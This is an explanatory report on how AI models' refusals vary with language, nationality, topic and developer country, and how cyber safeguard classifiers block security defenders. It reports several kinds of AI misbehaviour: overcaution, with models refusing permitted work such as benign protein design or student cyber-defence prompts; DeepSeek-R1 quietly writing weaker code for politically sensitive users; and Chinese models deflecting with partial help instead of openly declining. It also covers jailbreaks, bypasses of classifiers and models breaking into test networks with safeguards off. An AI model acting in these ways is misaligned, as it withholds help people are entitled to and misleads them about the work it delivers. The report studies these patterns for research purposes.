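The other three models almost never refused. Mistral 7B's refusal rate stayed at or below 0.02% in every region, Gemma 2 9B refused seven prompts in total, and GPT-4o mini refused none. Someone who had tested only Llama might have concluded that language models in general refuse more often for Asian identities, a pattern they would have missed by testing only GPT-4o mini.

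*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of models, found a similar pattern. It tested 16 open-weight models that were given identities based on gender, race, religion and disability, but not nationality. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10% of the time.

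The choice of identity also affected how often models refused, especially in some older models, but much less than the choice of model and task did. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overestimated the effect of identities. Newer versions weren't always more willing to answer. Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, refused more often than the first Gemma models.

### Requests about a country

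A model can also treat requests differently depending on which country they mention. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text and inserted each of 41 target groups, including 21 nationalities, into every request. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

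Requests to demean Mexicans were among the three most refused in every model, while those aimed at Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least refused. The rest of the ranking varied by model. GPT-4o often refused to demean Chinese people and Iranians, while Llama more often refused to demean Ethiopians and Congolese people.

The models were right to refuse these requests, which were harmful, but they protected some nationalities better than others. The gap doesn't show that Mexican users get more refusals, because none of the prompts included the user's country.

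Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* that refusal patterns do not differ across countries, which seems to contradict this. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and tested seven models. Half of the prompts were based on questions that are sensitive in China. An AI model rewrote those questions to fit other countries, including the United States, France and Russia.

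Yet they also reported that the models refused prompts about China and Russia most often, and prompts about the United States and France least often. The two statements are consistent if "patterns" refers to how the models compare with one another. Llama 3.1 8B refused many prompts and Mixtral 8x7B refused few, whichever country the prompts concerned. The choice of model affected refusals more than the country did.

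The size of that difference is uncertain because the prompts differed in more than the country's name. A question about a protest in Hong Kong and the matching question about France may not be equally sensitive. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided this problem by changing only the name of the group.

Election safeguards have produced much larger gaps. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) found that Gemini answered 17 of 24 prompts about the European election in Cyprus but only one of 24 about the election in Poland. This gap is between questions about different countries, so it doesn't show how Gemini treated Polish users in general.

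These results can all be true. GPT-5.2 could refuse more in English than in Swahili and still treat a Kenyan and a Briton alike when both write in English. A model could also be quicker to refuse insults against Mexicans without being less helpful to Mexicans. The studies also used different models and tasks, so one study finding a gap doesn't contradict another finding none.

### Tests from different places

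In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran automated users in five European countries and 15 US counties before the 2024 elections. For search engines, these users connected from different places. The European chatbot tests simulated the user's country only by changing the language of the prompt, so they can't separate the effect of a user's country from the effect of their language.

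Location can affect what a hosted model answers. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) found that Gemini adapted its search-based answers to the country of the network connection, even for requests sent through the API. ChatGPT instead adapted its answers to a location declared in the request, so a tester who changed only the country of the network connection could miss a location effect in ChatGPT.

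Models also use location where it isn't needed. According to *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1% of creative texts from five models contained stray location details when the prompt didn't include the user's location. When it did, the rate rose to as much as 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.3% for Qwen3 8B. These studies show that a location can reach the model and change the content of an answer, but they are not evidence of more refusals.

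Using a VPN for such tests can itself create differences. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared how 1,157 websites behaved over a VPN and over a local connection in five countries. The behaviour of 713 websites differed significantly in at least one country, so the main study used physical machines in each country. Tests of hosted models need the same caution because providers look for VPN use and may treat it as a warning sign.

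No published study appears to have changed only the account country on a current model. A good test would cover account country and network location together. Researchers could open several accounts in Singapore and several in Taiwan, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support both. The accounts would need the same plan and a similar age, with memory of earlier chats switched off.

Half of each group of accounts would then send requests from a machine in Singapore, and the other half from a machine in Taiwan. All would send the same English requests on the same days. If the Taiwanese accounts got more refusals from both places, the likely reason would be the account's country. If accounts from both countries got more refusals from the machine in Taiwan, the likely reason would be network location.

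This design can still mislead, because an account that suddenly appears abroad may look suspicious, and OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra more cautious for users it has flagged. If the accounts that moved got more refusals whichever way they moved, suspicion would explain the increase better than either country would.

The requests should also include security work, such as analysing malware or checking whether a flaw is exploitable. The experiments on stereotypes, elections and emotions can't show how a model responds to a Taiwanese defender who asks about a suspicious script. Such a request may trigger safety classifiers before the model's own tendencies affect the response.

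### What could cause the differences?

**English-heavy safety training** is the most obvious explanation for the language gaps. Developers do much of their refusal training and testing in English, so a model may learn refusals less well in other languages. The imbalance starts with the training text. Zhang and colleagues note that English makes up about 42.6% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and Swahili 0.01%.

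But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Copilot blocked fewer election questions in German than in Polish, although there is more German text online. Researchers could test this explanation by having professional translators put harmless and harmful requests into many languages. If safety training is thin in a language, the model should refuse fewer of both, whereas a model that refuses fewer harmless requests but still refuses the harmful ones is probably better at telling the two apart.

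**Surface wording** may matter more than meaning in triggering refusals. For example, GPT-5.2 refused neutral sentences that contained the words "Black person". In the hate-speech study, texts about nationality were the most overrepresented category among refusals, with a share 1.63 times their share of the original collections. Swear words mattered less, and in one collection only about a fifth of the refused texts contained any.

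Researchers could test whether wording affects refusals by writing each English request in ten ways that mean the same thing. Large differences in refusal rates among the ten would suggest that it does. A translation might then lower the refusal rate simply because it removes the words that trigger refusals.

If **stereotypes** are the cause, the model might treat an Iranian who asks about nuclear power as dangerous, or assume a villager won't understand the answer. Claude 3 Opus's remark about the small village is the most direct evidence for this. A proper test would include many countries and change only the nationality in the user's introduction. If the gap between nationalities persisted through every rewording, a trigger word would be an unlikely cause.

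It would also help to include the user's job in the test prompts. If the model responded the same way to "I am an Iranian hospital security analyst" and its British equivalent, but differently to "I am Iranian" and "I am British", it would be using nationality to fill in missing information. A defender could then avoid some refusals by describing their work.

**Deliberate local settings** are restrictions the provider chooses, as when X geoblocked some of Grok's image functions. They should be easier to recognize than refusal patterns learned in training. The user may see the same standard message each time, and the refusal rate may jump from one country to the next or on a particular date.

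Copilot's election blocks showed several signs of being deliberate. The chatbot displayed a standard message, the blocks seemed to come from a separate layer on top of the model, and the block rate for English prompts fell by 60 percentage points within three months. But Microsoft may not have intended the blocks to cover Greek less thoroughly than English.

Outsiders can look for a layer separate from the model, such as a filter, by sending the same requests through the provider's app and through its API. If only the app refuses, the model's training is probably not the cause. Providers could answer the question more directly by publishing refusal rates by account country and language, with the model's refusals counted separately from those of the filters around it.

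## Do models refuse differently according to the country that built them?

People who can't use one country's models often turn to another's. For example, a Russian programmer whose Claude account Anthropic has closed can still download an open-weight Chinese model. Whether that programmer then gets more refusals depends on the subject. Most Chinese models that researchers have tested are much more likely to refuse a political request if it concerns China. On biology, researchers found that refusals varied greatly by company but not clearly by country. There is less evidence on computer code, and the most relevant test used a model from January 2025.

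### Political requests about China

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on politics. It tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B).

In their main experiment, they varied several features of a request and tested every combination. The requests covered 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage and voter ID. The user wanted either to organise other people, for instance in a protest or a petition, or to write something alone, such as an opinion article. The user either supported or opposed the government's policy. The setting was China, a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns.

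This gave 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 requests, all of them lawful and nonviolent. Only the names of the cities and the government changed between settings. For example, one request was for help with a peaceful protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao, and in the foreign version the protest was in Lisbon and Porto. Another 12 requests about non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, served as a comparison.

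The table shows the share of English requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About invented towns | Organising others | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models refused requests about China more than three times as often as the same requests about foreign democracies. They treated invented towns much like foreign ones, so a place name alone didn't cause the refusals. Kimi K2.6 drew up a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

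The Chinese models also refused more often when the user wanted to organise people than when the user wanted to write alone, by 27.1 percentage points. Even when the user supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests for organising and 23.6% for writing. Opposing the government raised the refusal rate by only 15.0 points. Earlier research found that Chinese censors similarly left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

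The models separated criticism from organising less precisely than the censors did. They refused 42% of the requests to write criticism that didn't involve organising anyone. Liu and colleagues then asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four correctly classified 95.2% of this criticism as not organising anyone, so confusion about the request doesn't explain their refusals. The fourth, Doubao, often refused even to classify requests about organising people in China.

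The average for collective action combines very different results across models. Organising added 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but nothing for DeepSeek. It also added 8 points for non-political activities, so some of the effect may be general caution about organising people. The extra effect in politics was no longer statistically clear once the researchers allowed for having only four Chinese models.

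American models showed a weaker form of both patterns. They almost never refused requests about foreign democracies but refused 22.9% of those about China. These refusals may reflect caution about the user's safety, since organising a protest is more dangerous in Beijing than in Lisbon, but the experiment can't confirm this.

### Deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points. But the gap between requests about China and those about foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to under 20.

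These models are less open in Chinese than they may appear, because they often deflected, avoiding a request without openly declining it. For example, a user who wants to start a petition might get a description of the official complaints procedure, or advice so heavily qualified that little of it is usable. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

Researchers who only count refusals can mistake these answers for help, just as an automatic count missed the indirect refusals in Farsi. Liu and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting an answer as a refusal if it only redirected the user. Most of the 23% therefore seem to be answers that gave some help but held back the rest.

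When the researchers counted these partial answers as unhelpful too, the gap in Chinese rose from 18 to 32 points. That is still about half the gap in English, so deflection explains only part of the difference between the languages. The Chinese figures are less certain because they come from a preliminary sorting by two AI reviewers.

The topics a model refuses can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused many prompts on sensitive Chinese topics in both English and Chinese. It was more likely to refuse prompts about free speech and liberalism in China when they were in English, and prompts about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when they were in Chinese.

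### Biology prompts

Biology gives a very different picture. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent 19 models 141 requests for help with designing or analysing proteins on a computer. The requests came in sets of three, with the same kind of task but a different level of risk:

- **Benign** requests concerned an ordinary human protein.
- **Borderline** requests concerned a protein from a dangerous germ, such as the one that causes tuberculosis.
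- **Dual-use** requests concerned a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls.

Each model got every request five times. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Developer's country | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
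| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Two other Claude models refused about a third of the benign requests. The 13 models outside the Claude family, apart from Kimi and GPT-5.5, refused 6% or less. The model with the highest refusal rate and one of those with the lowest both came from China.

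Weidener and colleagues detected no effect of the developer's country on refusal rates. The median refusal rate on benign requests was 4.3% for American models and 1.5% for Asian ones, all from Chinese companies. If country made no difference, chance would produce a gap like this about 39% of the time (p = 0.393). They warned that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A few models account for most of the national averages. The Chinese models refused 16.8% of benign requests on average, but only 1.9% without Kimi. The American average was 22.2%, and it also falls to 1.9% without the Claude models and GPT-5.5. (Both American figures leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers treated as a comparison model.)

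A single update can affect refusals more than the country where a model was built. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate on benign requests rose by 43 percentage points. The update brought no improvement on the dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

A low refusal rate can be a bad sign. The researchers also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse. DeepSeek V3.2 (Chinese), Mistral Large 3 (French) and Llama 3.3 70B (American) each refused just one of 75 attempts.

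### Why might a national pattern appear in politics but not in biology?

The most obvious reason is that political sensitivities differ between countries, while the dangers of a toxin are much the same everywhere. China's content rules also give its developers a common set of political subjects to avoid. Companies seem to set their own limits on protein design, and the results suggest that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, set very different ones.

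Law may not be the whole explanation. Chinese models may also be politically cautious because their training text includes state media, or because companies restrict them more than the law requires, since mistakes can have serious consequences. Liu and colleagues could measure the models' behaviour but not trace it to any one of these causes.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues got their clearest result by comparing how each model responded to the same request about China and about another country. A model that refuses a lot in general would refuse a lot in both cases, so its general caution can't create the difference between them. RefusalBench compared average refusal rates for models from different countries, and those averages mix cautious and permissive companies.

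Liu and colleagues made that second kind of comparison and didn't find a clear national effect either. They tested the American and Chinese models on 58 harmful political requests, such as requests to rig elections or suppress opponents, and on 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests, and the American models refused 64.7%.

The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for the other requests, but chance could explain this (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-5.5 refused more of the political requests than DeepSeek did.

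With so few models, only a very large difference between countries would be detectable. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the clearest possible result, with every Chinese model stricter than every American one, would occur by chance one time in 70. RefusalBench included only one European model, so its result for Europe applies only to Mistral. Neither experiment included a model from India, Japan or South Korea.

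### Weaker code from DeepSeek-R1

A developer's country could matter to defenders if political training also affects the code a model writes. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested this on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

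CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. It added a phrase to the model's standing instructions saying whom the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which was irrelevant to the task. Each model attempted every task five times under each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the code for security flaws, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

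When no phrase was added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open-weight model in the same test. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it.

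The increase for Tibet could be partly luck, because it comes from one of 121 versions and amounts to about 20 additional flawed answers out of 250 (50 tasks with five attempts each). CrowdStrike also found significantly weaker code when the instructions mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet. This is better evidence of a pattern, but CrowdStrike didn't publish a rate for every version.

Subjects other than China's political sensitivities may also trigger refusals and flawed code. Tom's Hardware reported earlier figures from the same research, in which DeepSeek refused 61% of requests on behalf of Islamic State, which many governments treat as a terrorist organisation. Of the code it did write for the group, 42.1% was flawed. These figures can't be compared directly with the later ones because their baseline was higher, at about 23% flawed code according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs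 weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web app for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. The model's code for a football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

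CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something negative, and that this association spread to unrelated work. The test can't confirm this explanation, but it does show that a model can respond to a politically sensitive name by doing worse work instead of refusing. Users will find worse work harder to notice than a refusal.

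### What about newer Chinese models?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this coding test on newer models, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek V4 still has the problem. There is newer evidence on political writing, though.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, for example that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often a model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

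| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | −78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | −64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | −55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | −18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | +14 |

(Rounding explains why the last row doesn't quite add up.)

GLM 5.2, made by Z.ai, is the exception among the Chinese models because its rate fell by less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese developer evidently doesn't have to produce a model that avoids these subjects in every setting. Quelle and colleagues reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting them, so Z.ai's own service might behave differently.

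The researchers worded each of the 50 requests critical of China in four ways. Moonshot's hosted service blocked 55 of the resulting 200 prompts before Kimi K3 could answer. A filter caused those blocks, while the model itself may have caused the rest of Kimi's low score.

### A hosted Chinese service and the same model's downloaded weights

Chinese hosted models, like other hosted models, can have both trained refusals and a separate filter. People who run the downloaded weights on their own machines avoid the filter, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training.

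Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions sent to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When Spörer sent the same 20 questions to Kimi through an intermediary, the model answered them all. Kimi was evidently able and willing to answer, so the refusals must have come from something outside the model, such as a filter.

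The questions were about matters like revenue growth, and something in the accompanying report usually triggered the refusal. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". A mention of the Hong Kong protests in the American fashion company Ralph Lauren's report also led to refusals. But six of the 20 refusals on Moonshot's API concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing political.

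Such refusals were rare. Spörer counted 18 in 23,736 attempts with eight Chinese models, not including the 20 that Kimi later answered. No model from outside China refused any question. But Spörer reached three of the eight Chinese models only through intermediaries and recorded no refusals from them, so their developers' own services might have refused some questions.

CrowdStrike's test shows the effect of training. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong even though CrowdStrike ran the bare weights. Sometimes the model wrote a detailed plan for the code in its visible reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions carry over to models distilled from it.

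Someone who runs the weights can change the model, which a customer of the hosted service can't do. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to reduce political refusals in an open-weight Qwen model without retraining it, while keeping nearly all of its refusals of harmful requests.

A company in Europe or the United States can also host the downloaded weights and sell access to them. Its customers avoid the Chinese developer's filter, though the new host may add one of its own. Two people who use "DeepSeek" through different hosts can therefore get different results, so a comparison of models by country needs to state which service or copy the researchers tested.

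The difference could affect a defender's routine work. Suppose an analyst at a human rights group receives a phishing email that appears to come from a Tibetan organisation, and asks a hosted Chinese service whether the attachment is dangerous. The service's filter might block the request because of the email's political content, as DeepSeek's API did with the Moutai report. A downloaded copy of the model would not have that filter, but it could still refuse or do worse work because of what it had learned about Tibet.

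## How do cyber safeguards decide what to refuse, and how often do they stop defenders?

Most refusals that defenders encounter concern hacking rather than politics. An analyst might ask how unfamiliar software survives a restart in order to remove it permanently from a hospital server, but a malware author could ask the same question to copy the method.

Asking users about their purpose doesn't solve this, because anyone can claim a good one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, copy them and delete the day's activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with the same request with another, so an attacker would only need to find wording that worked.

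### Why providers have become more cautious

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

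According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed, but not that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

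Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single web file let the attacker run commands on the computer.

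### Anthropic's four classes of request

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts requests into four classes, and the table gives one defensive task for each.

| Class | What the classifiers should do | A defensive task in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block everything | Disguising a harmless test program to see whether antivirus software notices it |
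| High-risk dual use | Block for now | Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw in one's own server is dangerous |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Listing which of one's own systems are visible from the internet |
| Benign | Allow, apart from false alarms | Searching logs for signs of an intruder |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including evading antivirus software, but blocks those techniques because they often appear in real attacks and can do great harm.

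The high-risk class covers much of the daily work of professional testers. Anthropic acknowledged that whether this work is a legitimate test or a crime depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't establish either, so Anthropic expects to block such requests until it can better limit them to people it trusts.

These boundaries cause problems for some defenders. The high-risk class includes tests of industrial control systems and payment networks, so a power company that wants to test its own turbine controls should expect a block, while a shop that wants help configuring its firewall should not. A mistake at the power company could do more damage, but the company also has more reason to test.

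The rules on malware are also hard to apply. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is classed as benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst who wants to watch a broken sample run may have to repair it first, and that counts as debugging. Anthropic also warns users of its general models that malware analysis may be blocked, so even requests classed as benign may be refused.

A task can also change class as other tools become able to do it. Anthropic wants Fable to help people find flaws that other widely available models can already find, but not flaws that only Fable or a top expert could find. Its discussion of jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Jailbreaking a model that could find Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. This rule is difficult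 to apply to a new flaw because the classifier has to estimate how hard the flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

### Why the filters block requests that are probably harmless

A classifier estimates how risky a request is, and the provider chooses how much estimated risk to tolerate. Anthropic set its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

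To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 1,000 security requests, 980 from defenders and 20 from attackers, and a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent risk.

| | Block scores of 80 or more | Block scores of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Defenders' requests blocked | 20 of 980 | 147 of 980 |
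| Defenders' share of all blocks | 56% | 89% |

The lower threshold stops three more requests from attackers and 127 more from defenders, or about 42 extra defender requests for each extra attacker request. Defenders receive most of the blocks at both thresholds because there are so few attackers, even though the classifier is much more likely to block any given attacker than any given defender.

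If each false alarm takes ten minutes of a defender's time, the lower threshold uses up about 21 hours. That is worthwhile if it prevents one attack that would have closed a hospital, but it achieves nothing if the three attackers can get the same help from another model.

Anthropic also uses the margin against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only requests that are probably harmless, and still has to get past the rest of the filter to reach the dangerous ones. Anthropic believes the Amazon researchers' bypass reached only the probably harmless requests. The company knew the false alarms would frustrate users but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. For a provider in that position, the alternative to a wide margin may be to offer the model only to a few vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

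### Fallback and the false alarms after June 2026

Anthropic didn't say how much the classifier it added before Fable 5's return had increased false alarms in coding and debugging.

A later comparison between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, gives some idea of how the safeguards affect ordinary work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of Anthropic's published results, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests practical command-line tasks. A footnote attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

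The filter may have stopped more than the 5.1% of tasks that the gap in scores suggests, because a fallback model could have taken over the blocked tasks and solved some of them.

Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, but defenders are switched to Opus 4.8, an older model than the Opus 5 that biologists get. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who do security work to expect "high fallback rates". Switching back to Fable may not help, since the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Editing the request before retrying often works better.

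Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, but only in the categories with the lowest rates of false alarms. As of September 2026, those were biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models. Cybersecurity wasn't among them, so its filter presumably had a higher rate of false alarms.

An older model may also be easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model. A defender whose work moves to Opus may therefore lose some protection as well as some quality.

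### What the current models do

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A provider can cut blocks by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. If Anthropic is right that protection hasn't weakened, its classifiers must have become better at telling attacks from legitimate requests.

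In the invented example, a 55% cut would reduce the blocks at the lower threshold from 166 to 75. If 19 of those 75 still stopped attackers, the number of defenders' requests blocked would fall from 147 to 56.

Anthropic had already made a similar change in biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Evidently, a developer can narrow a wide margin after launch.

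OpenAI has become more cautious. Defenders were already facing high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The next month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cyber assistance again with GPT-6.2.

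OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first create "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for defenders. The safeguards can interrupt work that has no obvious connection with security, particularly when an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks) has been running for a long time. One monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task ends.

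The one result in the other direction comes from OpenAI's launch summary, where the company reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. This result covers many kinds of difficult requests, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for defenders. A security team could still find that Astra helps more with its reports but less with its penetration tests.

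### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

The most detailed evidence on how often models refuse defenders comes from older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live systems against professional attackers. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which refused 291 of the prompts (12.2%), even though all of them came from people with permission to defend the systems.

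| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack-related words | 30.5% |
| Without attack-related words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authority | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authority | 11.6% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
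| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means closing off settings and services that an intruder could use. It had the highest refusal rate in the study, 43.8%, yet Anthropic's current list classes most such work as benign. The rate may be based on few prompts, though. Seven refusals out of 16 would produce it, and the study's text doesn't give the number of prompts per task.

The 11 attack-related words included "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Prompts that contained one were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. But the published rates imply that there were only about 120 such prompts and that they account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause.

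Campbell and colleagues looked for that cause by training programs to predict which prompts the models had refused. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a prompt contained attack-related words or a claim of authority scored 0.572. A program given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled something harmful, and defenders can't avoid that resemblance by leaving out a few words.

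### How far can the competition results be trusted?

The three models date from 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their models and filters several times. The 12.2% figure could therefore be too high or too low for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The labels are also rough. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. A warning that something "could be used for" harm counted as a refusal, even if the model then helped. To check this method, three of the researchers read 200 answers. The search had marked 100 of them as refusals, while the readers, by majority vote, marked 70.

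Campbell and colleagues concluded that their rates are upper bounds, but this isn't certain. The search and the readers agreed on 160 of the 200 answers, which works out at 35 false refusals among the 100 answers that the search had marked as refusals and five missed refusals among the other 100. In the full data the search marked a much smaller share of answers, so missed refusals affect the total more. With the same error rates, about 102 of the 291 marked refusals would be false and about 105 of the other 2,099 answers would be missed refusals, so the total would hardly change. The overall rate may therefore be about right even though many of the individual labels are wrong.

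Most of the study's comparisons are also between different prompts. A student who writes "exploit" is probably asking for something riskier than one who doesn't, so the word itself may not explain the gap. The highest rate, 50% for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of authority, seems to come from only about ten prompts.

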